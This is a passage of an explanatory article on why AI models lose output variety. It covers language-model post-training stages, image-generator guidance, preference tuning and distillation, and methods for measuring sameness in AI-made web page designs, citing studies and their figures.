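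These two processes affect the similarity between models differently. When answers are lost by chance, different models can keep different ones, although a common answer is more likely to survive. The push that Sinha and colleagues describe favours whichever of the equally good answers was already most likely, so it would make two models more alike if they started with the same most likely answer.

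Some newer training methods sharpen a model's output distribution even at their optimum. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has a correct solution in its prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that the copy most favours answers resembling that solution. When the solutions come from the model's own correct answers, they are usually of the kind it already produces most often, so training makes that kind even more common. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation ended up in the region that the starting model slightly favoured, whatever the strength of the penalty, while GRPO with a penalty kept both regions.

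### How much variety each stage removes

The theory allows several causes, which can be tested by comparing the same model before and after each training stage. Early work concentrated on human feedback. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on it reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Later studies attributed the loss to other stages, depending on the task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the problem to instruction tuning, which trains models to follow instructions. On prompts for which every option should be equally likely, the tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts the gap in log-probability exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one.

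Most current pipelines begin post-training with instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers. The next stage is often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO does not use a separate reward model, but its optimum is the one derived above. The last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check, such as whether a sum is right.

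Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from every stage. It comes in several lines that share a base model. The Think line learned to reason step by step from answers written by two other models, and the Instruct line learned from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, removed the reasoning text, and measured variety as the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings. As a share of the base model's variety, this is what remained:

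| Line | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety came in instruction tuning, which removed 62% of the base model's variety. The Instruct line lost a large part of its variety in DPO. Its instruction tuning started from the tuned Think model rather than the base model, and raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level.

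Instruction tuning uses the same loss function as pretraining, so the model learns to reproduce whatever variety its examples contain. Examples from two related teacher models have a narrow range, and training on a broader set can restore some of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that this kind of training has no built-in tendency towards collapse and can move a model towards the target variety whether it starts with too little or too much.

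The 93% for RL-Zero seems to be only weak evidence against the theory that reinforcement learning narrows a model by itself, because these models had learned much less. They solved 50 to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think. Their rewards also had nothing to do with many of the 15 tasks. Their stories were about as varied as the base model's, but a judging model preferred them to the base model's only about half the time. Where the reward applied directly, reinforcement learning could remove a lot of variety. On GSM8K, the final stage of the Instruct line removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's.

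Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, for six tasks with checkable results. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the loss there was real narrowing. The share that remained was 57 to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on one programming test, and below 10% on another. Stories can't be filtered for correctness, but the number of effectively different stories per 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The judging model still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The vocabulary became more varied as the content narrowed, so checking only for repeated phrases would miss the loss.

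Turning off the Think models' step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the variety of their answers at any training stage, but accuracy on the harder mathematics and programming tasks dropped by about 30%. The loss of variety therefore seems to come from what the models learned, not from reasoning before they answer.

Two other studies also used cosine distance to measure variety at the same stages in other models. In one, Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3, another open model, continue poems. The variety of its continuations was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage roughly halved the variety, but the larger absolute drop came before the model was trained on any preference data, so typicality bias in people's ratings cannot have caused that drop directly.

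Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. They conclude that answers are already very similar after instruction tuning and that later stages add only a little. Their figures support this conclusion better for Olmo 3 than for Tulu 3. After instruction tuning, the average similarity was 0.79 and 0.81 for the two sizes of Olmo 3, and 0.71 and 0.73 for the two sizes of Tulu 3. The Tulu 3 averages are close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, so they are weak evidence that the answers share an idea. After DPO, the Tulu 3 averages rose to 0.80 and 0.82.

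The three studies use different prompts, embeddings and sampling settings, so their raw scores are not comparable. A safer comparison is the share of the remaining variety that each model lost in DPO:

| Model and task | Variety lost in DPO | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | 11% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | 37% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B and 32B, open-ended queries | 15% and 13% | Fortier and colleagues |
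| Tulu 3 8B and 70B, open-ended queries | 33% and 32% | Fortier and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 48% | Zhang and colleagues |

The training stage responsible for the default answer varies between models. Preference training removes a tenth of the remaining variety in one case and almost half in another, and it removes least where instruction tuning has left little variety.

### Where the leading answer comes from

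Losing variety does not determine which answer survives. To find where that answer comes from, Fortier and colleagues controlled the examples used in instruction tuning. They trained the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used the comparisons they were watching for. The trained model still had clear favourites for most topics, such as a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia and a shadow for doubt. These could not have come from the new examples, and pretraining is the obvious source.

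They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and repeated the process. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, its average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison reached only 1 to 12%. The model did not adopt implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, from one example. It needed five to seven copies to adopt the sandwich metaphor for time, while a single copy was enough to strengthen the river metaphor.

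Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a default but not introduce one. The sandwich result contradicts the strict version of this claim, because enough copies of the example did make the sandwich a default. Even a single example was seen 14 times, since the selected model had gone through the training set that often. Commercial instruction data can contain millions of examples, and if hundreds of them compare time to a river, they could plausibly create a default that the base model lacked. The experiment does show that a default needs far fewer instruction-tuning examples if pretraining has already made it likely.

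Base models also have favourites under the right prompt. Fortier and colleagues first gave three base models a plain opening, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and got varied continuations, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the answers narrowed sharply, with no post-training at all. These were the most common comparisons and their shares:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
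|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

One explanation is that a base model has learned from many kinds of writers, and a bare opening doesn't indicate which kind to imitate. The cheerful assistant phrase suggests a writer who gives conventional answers. Sample metaphors had a similar effect. After three well-known metaphors, Llama compared time to a river in 82% of its answers and to a thief in 17%. After three less conventional ones, those shares fell to 27% and 2%, and the other answers used 26 different comparisons.

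The table's results for time are a real case of the three-answer example. Olmo and Qwen share a favourite and would match in at least 65% of trials. Llama and Olmo are each just as repetitive but have different favourites, so they could match in at most 24%. For doubt and language, all three models share a favourite comparison, which suggests that different collections of web text can teach the same order of preference.

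Post-training can change that order. The base version of Olmo 3 7B favoured the thief under the assistant phrase, but the examples that Fortier and colleagues published from its three post-trained versions all use a river, as do those from the larger Olmo and both Tulu models. After they instruction-tuned Llama themselves, its leading comparison for language changed from a bridge to a map, and the one for nostalgia from a time machine to a photograph. Post-training might therefore make models more similar by moving several of them from different leading comparisons to the same one. The published examples can't establish how often this happens, because there is only one per model and stage.

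These base models are not free of chatbot influence either. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to give uniform answers, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have included more assistant-style text. Even a favourite answer that appears before post-training could therefore come from another chatbot.

### Which answer leads and how far it leads

Fortier et al. and Karouzos et al. both find that outputs have already narrowed strongly by the end of instruction tuning, before any training on preference data or verifiable rewards. Human raters therefore can't be the only cause. A developer who changes only the preference stage will still see much of the narrowing, at least in models like the Think line.

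Fortier and colleagues attribute the narrowing to pretraining and say instruction tuning reveals it, so they doubt that more varied instruction data would solve the problem. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the timing and steepness of the loss to the post-training data, and they advise drawing examples from more than one or two teacher models. They disagree partly because the metaphor experiments track which answer leads, while the comparison of Olmo's lines tracks how much variety remains, whatever the leading answer is. A base model can slightly favor the river, and narrow training examples can then make that answer nearly certain.

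Karouzos and colleagues and Fortier and colleagues disagree on whether better data would help in the end. Think and Instruct finished at 38 and 34% despite their different data, which Karouzos and colleagues read as a common floor that data alone may not raise. But the two lines are not independent tests, because they share a base model and Instruct also went through Think's instruction tuning. They also differ in several ways at once, including answer format and teachers. Fortier and colleagues trained only one small model on about a thousand examples and did not examine any pretraining data. They also report that the frequency of a comparison in pretraining text does not by itself predict which comparison wins.

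A more decisive experiment would train several unrelated base models on the same broad instruction data, and one base model on several unrelated instruction datasets. If the default answers depended mainly on the base model, pretraining would be the main source. If they depended mainly on the instruction data, companies could make their models' answers less alike by changing that data. Neither study ran such an experiment at a realistic scale.

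For an open model, a reader can run a smaller version of the test on a particular default answer. They can give the base model the prompt both as a plain sentence to complete and with an assistant-style opening, then give each post-trained version the same prompt as an ordinary request, collecting about 50 answers from each. If the default is already the most common answer to the plain sentence, it very probably comes from pretraining. If it appears only with the assistant-style opening, the model could produce it before post-training, but only in some contexts. If it first appears after instruction tuning, that suggests it came from the example answers used in tuning. Companies with closed models rarely release the base versions, so this evidence is indirect for most commercial chatbots.

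## Finding what narrows the output of image generators

Image generators can lose variety in training, as language models do, and then lose more when they generate pictures. Most of the ones researchers have tested are diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having the model predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, which depends on the seed. The model predicts the noise, the software removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, usually 20 to 100 times, until a clean picture remains. The prompt influences every prediction. Different seeds give different starting noise, which should lead to different pictures, but several common techniques reduce the effect of the starting noise.

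### Guidance towards the prompt

At each step, most text-to-image software has the model make two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε(x, no prompt) + w · [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, no prompt)]

Here x is the noisy picture, ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the result is the model's ordinary prediction given the prompt. Higher values move the picture further in the direction that distinguishes pictures with this caption from pictures in general.

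In theory, this steers towards a sharpened distribution:

p_w(picture | prompt) ∝ p(picture | prompt) · p(prompt | picture)^(w − 1)

The last factor measures how strongly a picture suggests the prompt. Suppose that pictures captioned "a dog" come in three equally common kinds: portraits, dogs running in a park and dogs asleep in a cluttered room. Suppose the chance of this caption, given the picture, is 0.9 for the portraits, 0.6 for the running dogs and 0.3 for the sleeping dogs. At w = 4, guidance changes their shares from a third each to 75%, 22% and 3%. Guidance therefore favours the pictures that most clearly fit the prompt, whereas a low temperature favours whatever is already common. The pictures that fit best are probably similar for models trained on similar captioned pictures, so guidance could also make different companies' pictures more alike, although the studies of guidance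 described here did not test this.

The formula only roughly describes what comes out. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) says guidance "approximately corresponds" to a sharpened distribution, and *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) explains why the match is inexact. At any one noise level, the guided prediction points towards the sharpened distribution for that level. But the software moves each picture through a series of levels, and the final pictures don't follow the sharpened distribution. In a one-dimensional example, the software kept producing points in a mode that the sharpened distribution had removed. The percentages for the dogs therefore show the direction of the effect, not its exact size.

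Experiments confirm that stronger guidance reduces variety. Metzer and colleagues generated pictures with the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2, a 2026 model, at several guidance scales. At w = 1, pictures from the same prompt varied widely in layout, light, pose and style. At 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, every picture of a corgi in space showed the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still showed different buildings at w = 13, so the same setting can reduce variety much more for one prompt than for another. For the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that the Vendi score fell as w rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

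Tests that score one picture per prompt can hide this loss. If a model draws a given prompt correctly with probability q, the chance of at least one correct picture in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose one model succeeds 40% of the time on each of two prompts, while another succeeds 90% of the time on the first and never on the second. With one attempt per prompt, the second model averages 45% and the first 40%. With ten attempts, the first model reaches 99%, while the second reaches only 50%.

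Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, found this pattern when they made 256 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On a benchmark of requested objects and attributes, a guidance strength of w = 7 scored best with one attempt. With a few more attempts, w = 3.5 overtook it, and eventually so did w = 1. Strong guidance made more prompts succeed reliably, but it also left more prompts that never succeeded. Moderate guidance did not always have this drawback, since w = 3.5 stayed ahead at every number of attempts with FLUX.1-dev on the same benchmark.

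### Tuning on human preferences

Developers can also tune an image generator to score highly on a reward model that predicts which pictures people prefer. As with language models, this narrows the generator's output towards the pictures the reward model favors.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, compared FLUX.1-dev with versions tuned by three existing methods, all using the same reward model. They wrote 3,200 prompts that explicitly requested different faces, art styles, layouts or photographic tones, and scored how much the pictures varied. A lower score means more variety for faces, and a higher score means more variety for the other three:

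| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Reward | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |

The two methods that raised the reward reduced every kind of variety, and Flow-GRPO cut the style score by three quarters. This is worse than having a strong default, because the tuned models did not produce the variety that the prompts called for. SRPO did not raise the reward, and only its tones became less varied. The loss therefore seems to come from optimizing for a higher reward rather than from tuning itself.

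The reward model's bias explains much of this narrowing. Chen and colleagues describe an oily, over-rendered picture, generated from a minimalist prompt, that the reward model scored highly but a person scored low. When they added to the reward a score for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO's style score recovered from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tone score from 0.168 to 0.316. They also developed a correction for the reward model's bias, and the model tuned with it produced more varied images than the untuned model on all four measures. They had an interest in showing a large contrast with existing methods, but the result fits the explanation.

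*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that tuning sometimes added people nobody had requested, and that pictures drifted towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a style. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that pictures became unnaturally dark with one reward model and oversaturated with another. With the second reward model, picture quality collapsed at around step 160 of training while the reward kept rising.

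*Pref-GRPO* attributes the problem partly to the way GRPO rescales rewards. GRPO divides each picture's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, so four pictures with scores of 0.360, 0.361, 0.362 and 0.363 get the same training signals as four with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Once all the pictures are about equally good, training still responds just as strongly to small score differences that may only reflect the reward model's quirks.

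Different reward models give high scores to different looks, so preference tuning doesn't necessarily make two companies' pictures alike. It would if the companies used the same reward model, or ones that score similar looks highly.

### Fewer steps from noise to picture

Generating an image in 50 steps is slow, so developers often use a form of distillation in which a student model learns from the original model to generate images in about one to eight steps. The student often turns different starting noise into similar images.

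Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, looked for the point at which the output narrows. They used the noise prediction at each step of SDXL, an earlier Stable Diffusion model, to estimate what the finished picture would look like. SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to settle the composition, while its distilled versions, trained to generate images in fewer steps, settled it in the first step.

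*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) offers experimental evidence that that step helps cause the loss of variety. When the teacher handled the first part of the process and a four-step student did its usual last three steps, most of the lost variety returned. Gandikota and Bau tried a similar combination and claim that its pictures were more varied than SDXL's own. Part of their evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones as a group. It was 10.8 for the combination, 12.7 for SDXL and 15.5 for the student. But this measure reflects both realism and variety, so it can't establish the claim alone.

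Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks. Every student was ahead with one picture per prompt, but the teacher overtook it within 256 pictures in 16 of the 20 comparisons. They also measured variety directly on three prompts that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo student both always drew correctly. The average cosine distance between embeddings of the teacher's pictures was 2.5 to 3.4 times that of the student's.

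One student, LCM-SDXL, stayed ahead of its teacher on all four benchmarks, so having few steps does not by itself cause the loss. To isolate the cause, Wang and colleagues trained students with the same design, teacher (FLUX.1-dev) and pictures, and changed only the training objective:

| Objective | What it trains the student to do | Variety within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | Match the teacher's overall distribution and fool a discriminator | Fell sharply during training |
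| ADD | Fool a discriminator | Stayed well below the teacher's |
| MeanFlow | Follow the teacher's path from noise to picture | Stayed nearly constant |

Distribution matching usually minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, which is an average over the student's own pictures. Suppose the teacher produces eight equally common kinds of picture and the student produces only one of them, perfectly. The divergence is then ln 8, or about 2.1. By comparison, a picture that the student makes a billion times as often as the teacher enters the average with a value of about 21. A student that can't copy everything therefore gets a lower divergence by dropping some kinds of picture than by drawing them badly. The discriminator adds a weakness familiar from GANs, because it scores pictures one at a time. MeanFlow avoids both problems because each starting noise has its own path.

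Guidance worsened the loss of variety but did not fully account for it. The DMD2 student's outputs became less varied late in training even with guidance set to 1, and did so faster at higher settings.

### Captions and prompts written by language models

Many web captions describe their pictures poorly, so developers often have a captioning model write new ones for training. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes mixing five machine-written captions per picture with the original web text. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) also used several captions per picture, and had a model improve web captions that only partly matched while preserving names and other specific details. In *i1* (2026), five captions per picture gave better results than one, especially with fewer training pictures.

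Machine-written captions could narrow a generator's output if they leave out what makes each picture unusual. *CaptionSmiths* (2025) found that ordinary captioning models wrote generic captions with a limited vocabulary. If a 1930s clinic and a modern one are both captioned "a white building", the generator has less chance to learn what "1930s", "modern" and "clinic" mean. Prompts for either clinic may then produce the same building.

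But the vague caption could also have the opposite effect. It now accompanies two kinds of building, which should make the generator's response to "a white building" more varied. *CaptionSmiths* did not test image generators, and the 2024 experiments measured how well pictures matched the prompt, how appealing they were and how realistic they looked, but not how much pictures from one prompt varied. Machine-written captions are therefore a plausible cause of narrowing, but this work provides no direct evidence that they are.

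A language model can also affect the picture after training, by rewriting the user's prompt. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation, the chat model automatically revises prompts before its image tool uses them. In the documentation's example, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt describes both animals as "cute and friendly" and adds "a warm, heartwarming style", though the user requested neither.

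The remaining variety then comes from the language model, which may rewrite one prompt in different ways, and from the image generator, which may draw different pictures from one rewrite. Rewrites are usually longer than the original, and longer prompts tend to make repeated pictures more alike, so the image generator probably adds less variety. The language model can make up for this only if its rewrites differ. As with the layout decisions for a web page, a language model that used one of eight styles 90% of the time would add at most 0.75 bits of variety, compared with 3 bits if it chose evenly. Rewriting could thus increase variety or carry the language model's defaults into the pictures, but neither OpenAI's documentation nor the experiments above include a measurement of its effect.

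OpenAI's tool returns the revised prompt with each picture, so a developer can trace the source of a shared feature. If eight pictures share a warm glow and all eight revised prompts mention warmth, the language model probably introduced the glow. If the prompts don't mention warmth, the image generator is the likelier source.

### Which causes apply to commercial systems

Nearly all the measurements come from models with published weights, because researchers can change their settings and retrain them. For closed systems, much of the explanation depends on the assumption that companies use the same common techniques.

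| Cause | Evidence that it narrows output | Use in current commercial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Measured on several open models | Documented for models with published weights, such as FLUX.2; inferred for closed ones |
| Preference tuning | Measured on FLUX.1-dev | Inferred for closed systems |
| Few-step training | Measured; depends on the objective | Documented for fast models with published weights, such as Z-Image-Turbo; inferred for closed ones |
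| Machine-written captions | Indirect | Documented for open models, such as Nucleus-Image; inferred for closed ones |
| Prompt rewriting | Indirect | Documented for OpenAI's image tool |

Speed alone is weak evidence of few-step training. A newer OpenAI guide, also titled *Image generation*, recommends GPT Image 2.5 Flare for fast everyday use, but a model can be fast because it is small or runs on better hardware.

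### Realism, consistency and diversity

Guidance and few-step training often improve individual pictures but make a set of them less varied. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) mapped this trade-off for four versions of Stable Diffusion in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*. They generated ten pictures for each of 5,000 captions under different settings, and scored how realistic the pictures were, how well they matched the caption (consistency) and how much they differed from one another (diversity).

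Realism and consistency mostly improved together, while diversity fell. Raising guidance from about 1 to 3 gave the largest gain in consistency, and above 7.5 realism usually stopped improving. Generating many pictures and keeping only those that best matched the prompt had a similar but weaker effect. The oldest model, version 1.5, gave the most varied pictures for a single caption, while SDXL matched the captions best. *GRADE*, with its separate measure of default attributes, also found less variety in some newer models.

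Astolfi and colleagues also asked models for pictures of 27 everyday objects in six regions, such as a car in Africa. As they chose settings for greater realism, the pictures became less varied and differed more in quality between regions.

These models are now old, but later work finds the same trade-off in their successors. Chen and colleagues (2025) found one between reward and variety. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) reported that existing methods for adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 often made pictures less appealing or less faithful to the prompt, and proposed a method that reduces these losses. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) compared methods on SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and a version of FLUX.2. Its own method gave better pictures than two older ones at the same level of variety. Part of the trade-off therefore depends on the method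 used to generate pictures, even when the model stays the same.

Metzer and colleagues calculated how much of this narrowing is unavoidable. They measured the distance between the guided pictures and those the model would produce for the same prompt at w = 1. They proved that, for a given model, a better match with the prompt always requires some minimum distance, and that each further gain adds more distance than the last. They also defined coverage as the share of everything the model can produce that remains likely. On a logarithmic scale, the coverage lost to guidance equals the gain in match plus the distance. In their tests, ordinary guidance moved the pictures further than the minimum, which leaves room for better methods. The limit applies to a fixed model, so a better-trained one could match prompts well with little guidance and keep more of its variety.

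### A loop of pictures and descriptions

One experiment made the defaults of image models easier to see by letting them accumulate. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, and LLaVA, a model that describes images, described it in up to 50 words. The description became the next prompt, and the cycle ran for 100 rounds without human involvement.

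The experiment began with 100 scene descriptions. A search over 2,000 rounds made them as different from one another as possible by repeatedly replacing the least unusual one. Each description started seven runs, with the describing model set to a different temperature in each, from 0.1 to 1.3, for 700 runs in total. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal. Its pictures moved from a politician with a newspaper to people reading in a library, then to a luxurious room, which finally turned red.

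The descriptions changed quickly at first, but the rate of change levelled off after about 20 rounds. The final pictures repeatedly showed the same subjects, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. The researchers call them "visual elevator music". Grouping the 700 final descriptions by embedding gave 12 clusters.

The number 12 is approximate. The same procedure mostly found 15 to 20 clusters at each single temperature, and combining the runs can't reduce the number of motifs that exist. Hintze and colleagues take the lower combined figure as a sign that the temperatures share motifs. The pictures support this, but the lower figure also shows how much the count depends on the clustering. Some clusters are also broad, such as "sports and action imagery". It is safer to conclude that very different starting points led to a small set of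 familiar subjects, and that more randomness in the descriptions didn't prevent it.

The researchers also tested other models, combining four image generators with four describing models and running each pair from 40 starting prompts. The pictures again ended in groups of similar images. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed per round, while the choice of generator accounted for 0.2%. These figures don't show whether the describing model or the generator determined the motifs.

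Hintze attributes the motifs mainly to the training pictures, which reflect what people like to photograph, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training data. The instructions, which asked for descriptions in "vivid, artistic terms", may also have contributed, as may SDXL's guidance setting of 7.5. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes switched to another generic motif after several hundred rounds.

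The loop is good evidence that the models share a tendency towards certain subjects, but it greatly magnifies it. Suppose that in each round an unusual scene has a 10% chance of becoming a stock scene, and a stock scene has a 1% chance of becoming unusual again. Starting from an unusual scene, the chance of a stock scene is 10% after one round, 82% after 20 and 91% after 100. Someone who enters a prompt once gets only the first round, in which the original wording still determines most of the picture. The experiment also compares the ends of runs that began with different prompts, not repeated pictures from the same prompt. Measuring how strong the lighthouse default is in ordinary use would require giving a generator an open prompt such as "a place by the sea" many times and counting the lighthouses.

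## Judging sameness in web page layouts and styles

Two dentists' home pages can have different names, photographs and colours and still share a design: a headline beside a large photo, three cards for treatments, a row of testimonials and a booking form. Comparing the text would miss this similarity, and comparing screenshots doesn't detect it reliably. A measure of similarity between web pages has to change when the arrangement changes, but not when only the wording, icons or spacing do.

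### Comparing pages one segment at a time

One option is to measure appearance and structure separately. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), which proposes a way to get more varied output, calculates one Vendi score from screenshots of the pages and another from their code with the content removed.

In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) trained a similarity score to treat structural changes as meaningful and cosmetic ones as unimportant. They made examples of both by editing parts of AI-made pages. Cosmetic edits changed things like the text, icons, colours or spacing. Structural edits deleted, copied or reordered elements, or turned a row into a column. A standard image embedding hardly distinguished the two, with a median cosine similarity between the original and edited versions of 0.980 after cosmetic edits and 0.966 after structural ones. After the researchers trained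 an extra layer to ignore cosmetic edits, the medians were 0.945 and 0.879.

To compare two pages, the software first divides each into segments, such as a navigation bar, a table or a panel. A segment's weight depends on its area and is highest if it is visible when the page opens. The software then pairs the segments of one page with those of the other, leaving a segment unpaired if nothing on the other page is similar enough. The layout similarity is

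S_layout = Σ min(wᵢ, wⱼ) · sᵢⱼ / max(W_A, W_B)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of two paired segments, wᵢ and wⱼ are their weights, and W_A and W_B are the total weights of the two pages. The final score adds a small part for colour:

S = 0.9 · S_layout + 0.1 · S_colour

Suppose two dental pages each have a navigation bar with a weight of 0.1, a headline area with a weight of 0.5 and one more section with a weight of 0.4. The navigation bars have a similarity of 0.9 and the headline areas 0.8. The last sections, a grid of treatments and a timeline of a first visit, don't match. The layout similarity is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.49. If the colours have a similarity of 0.6, the overall similarity, S, is about 0.50, and the distinctiveness of the pair, 1 − S, is also about 0.50. Even if the two pages had no colours in common, their distinctiveness would rise only to 0.56. The score therefore mainly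 measures layout, and it would barely change if many pages used the same palette.

Rusia and colleagues tested the score on 100 pairs of designs that they had not used to develop it. Reviewers who did not know which models had made the designs judged whether each pair would pass as two distinct designs or whether one was a rehash of the other. The score had an AUC of 0.85, which means that a random "rehash" pair scored as more similar than a random "distinct" pair 85% of the time.

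In another check, three reviewers chose which of two pairs of pages was more alike. The segment score matched their joint choice in 82.5% of the 80 clear cases, compared with 61.3% for an ordinary embedding of the whole page. The reviewers agreed with each other 85% of the time. The 82.5% may be slightly too high, because the researchers used these cases to choose between scoring methods. The best AI judge, xAI's Grok 4.6, agreed with people more often, at 88.5%. But when the researchers changed designs in three graded steps, the segment score moved consistently in all 18 series, while Grok's ratings did so in only 15.

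### Fifteen models and 160 briefs

Rusia and colleagues wrote 80 pairs of design briefs, short descriptions of a screen to build. The two briefs in a pair had the same goal, such as an account settings page, but were for products in different fields. None of the briefs specified a visual style or a way to organise the screen. Fifteen models from ten companies each produced one design per brief, 2,400 in total, and human designers worked from the same briefs. These were the average distinctiveness scores:

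| Designs compared | Models | Human designs |
|---|---|---|
| Same brief | 0.592, between different companies' models | 0.764, between a human design and a model's |
| Same goal, different product field | 0.581, within one model | 0.902, between two human designs |
| Unrelated tasks | 0.811, within one model | not given |

The margins of error on the first two rows are below 0.02, so the gaps are not sampling noise. Mistakes in following the briefs don't explain them either, since each model met between 93.4 and 99.2% of the requirements on average, and the human designs met 98.0%.

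Checking the requirements matters because a failed design can easily look original. When Rusia and colleagues later tested 18 more models, Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810 for distinctiveness from the original 15, higher than the human designs, but it met only 73.7% of the requirements.

### What the human designs can and can't establish

The figure of 0.764 compares human designs with model designs, so it does not measure how varied the human designs are. It would be high even if every designer had used the same layout, provided no model had used it. The study does not compare different people's designs for the same brief.

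To illustrate how much room a brief leaves, Rusia and colleagues listed 51 defensible structures for one example screen and calculated that two independent designers would pick the same one only 3% of the time. But they based the probabilities on a language model's judgement of how conventional each choice was, not on what designers do.

The 0.902 figure compares human designs with each other, so the human designs are unlikely to share a single layout, but it is still a generous baseline. The designs came from several people, so a pair may have two different designers, while each model is compared only with itself. The designers also adapted examples from public galleries, which the models did not receive. Starting from a different example each time would make two designs differ even if the designer did little to adapt them to each product. The human pairs were more distinct than one model's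 designs for unrelated tasks, which suggests that using different examples or different designers contributed a lot to the gap. A fairer test would give examples to both people and models, or to neither.

The researchers all work for Kombai, a company that sells AI tools for interface design, and one of the galleries was Kombai's own. They disclose this, but it is still a reason for independent researchers to repeat the human comparison. The six types of screen were listings, dashboards, forms, tables, detail pages and settings. None was a marketing page, so the scores can't be applied directly to a dentist's landing page.

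The benchmark shows that the models' designs were closer to each other than to these human designs. This is consistent with a shared default layout, but it doesn't show how much less varied the models' designs are than ordinary human designs.

The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the most distinctive designs compared with other companies' models, at 0.646, but its own designs changed least when the product changed, at 0.472. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the least distinctive designs, at 0.547, but ranked fifth of 15 for changing its own designs between products, at 0.615. Across all 15 models, the ranking for differing from other companies' models was essentially unrelated to the ranking for varying designs between products.

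### From purple gradients to cream and terracotta

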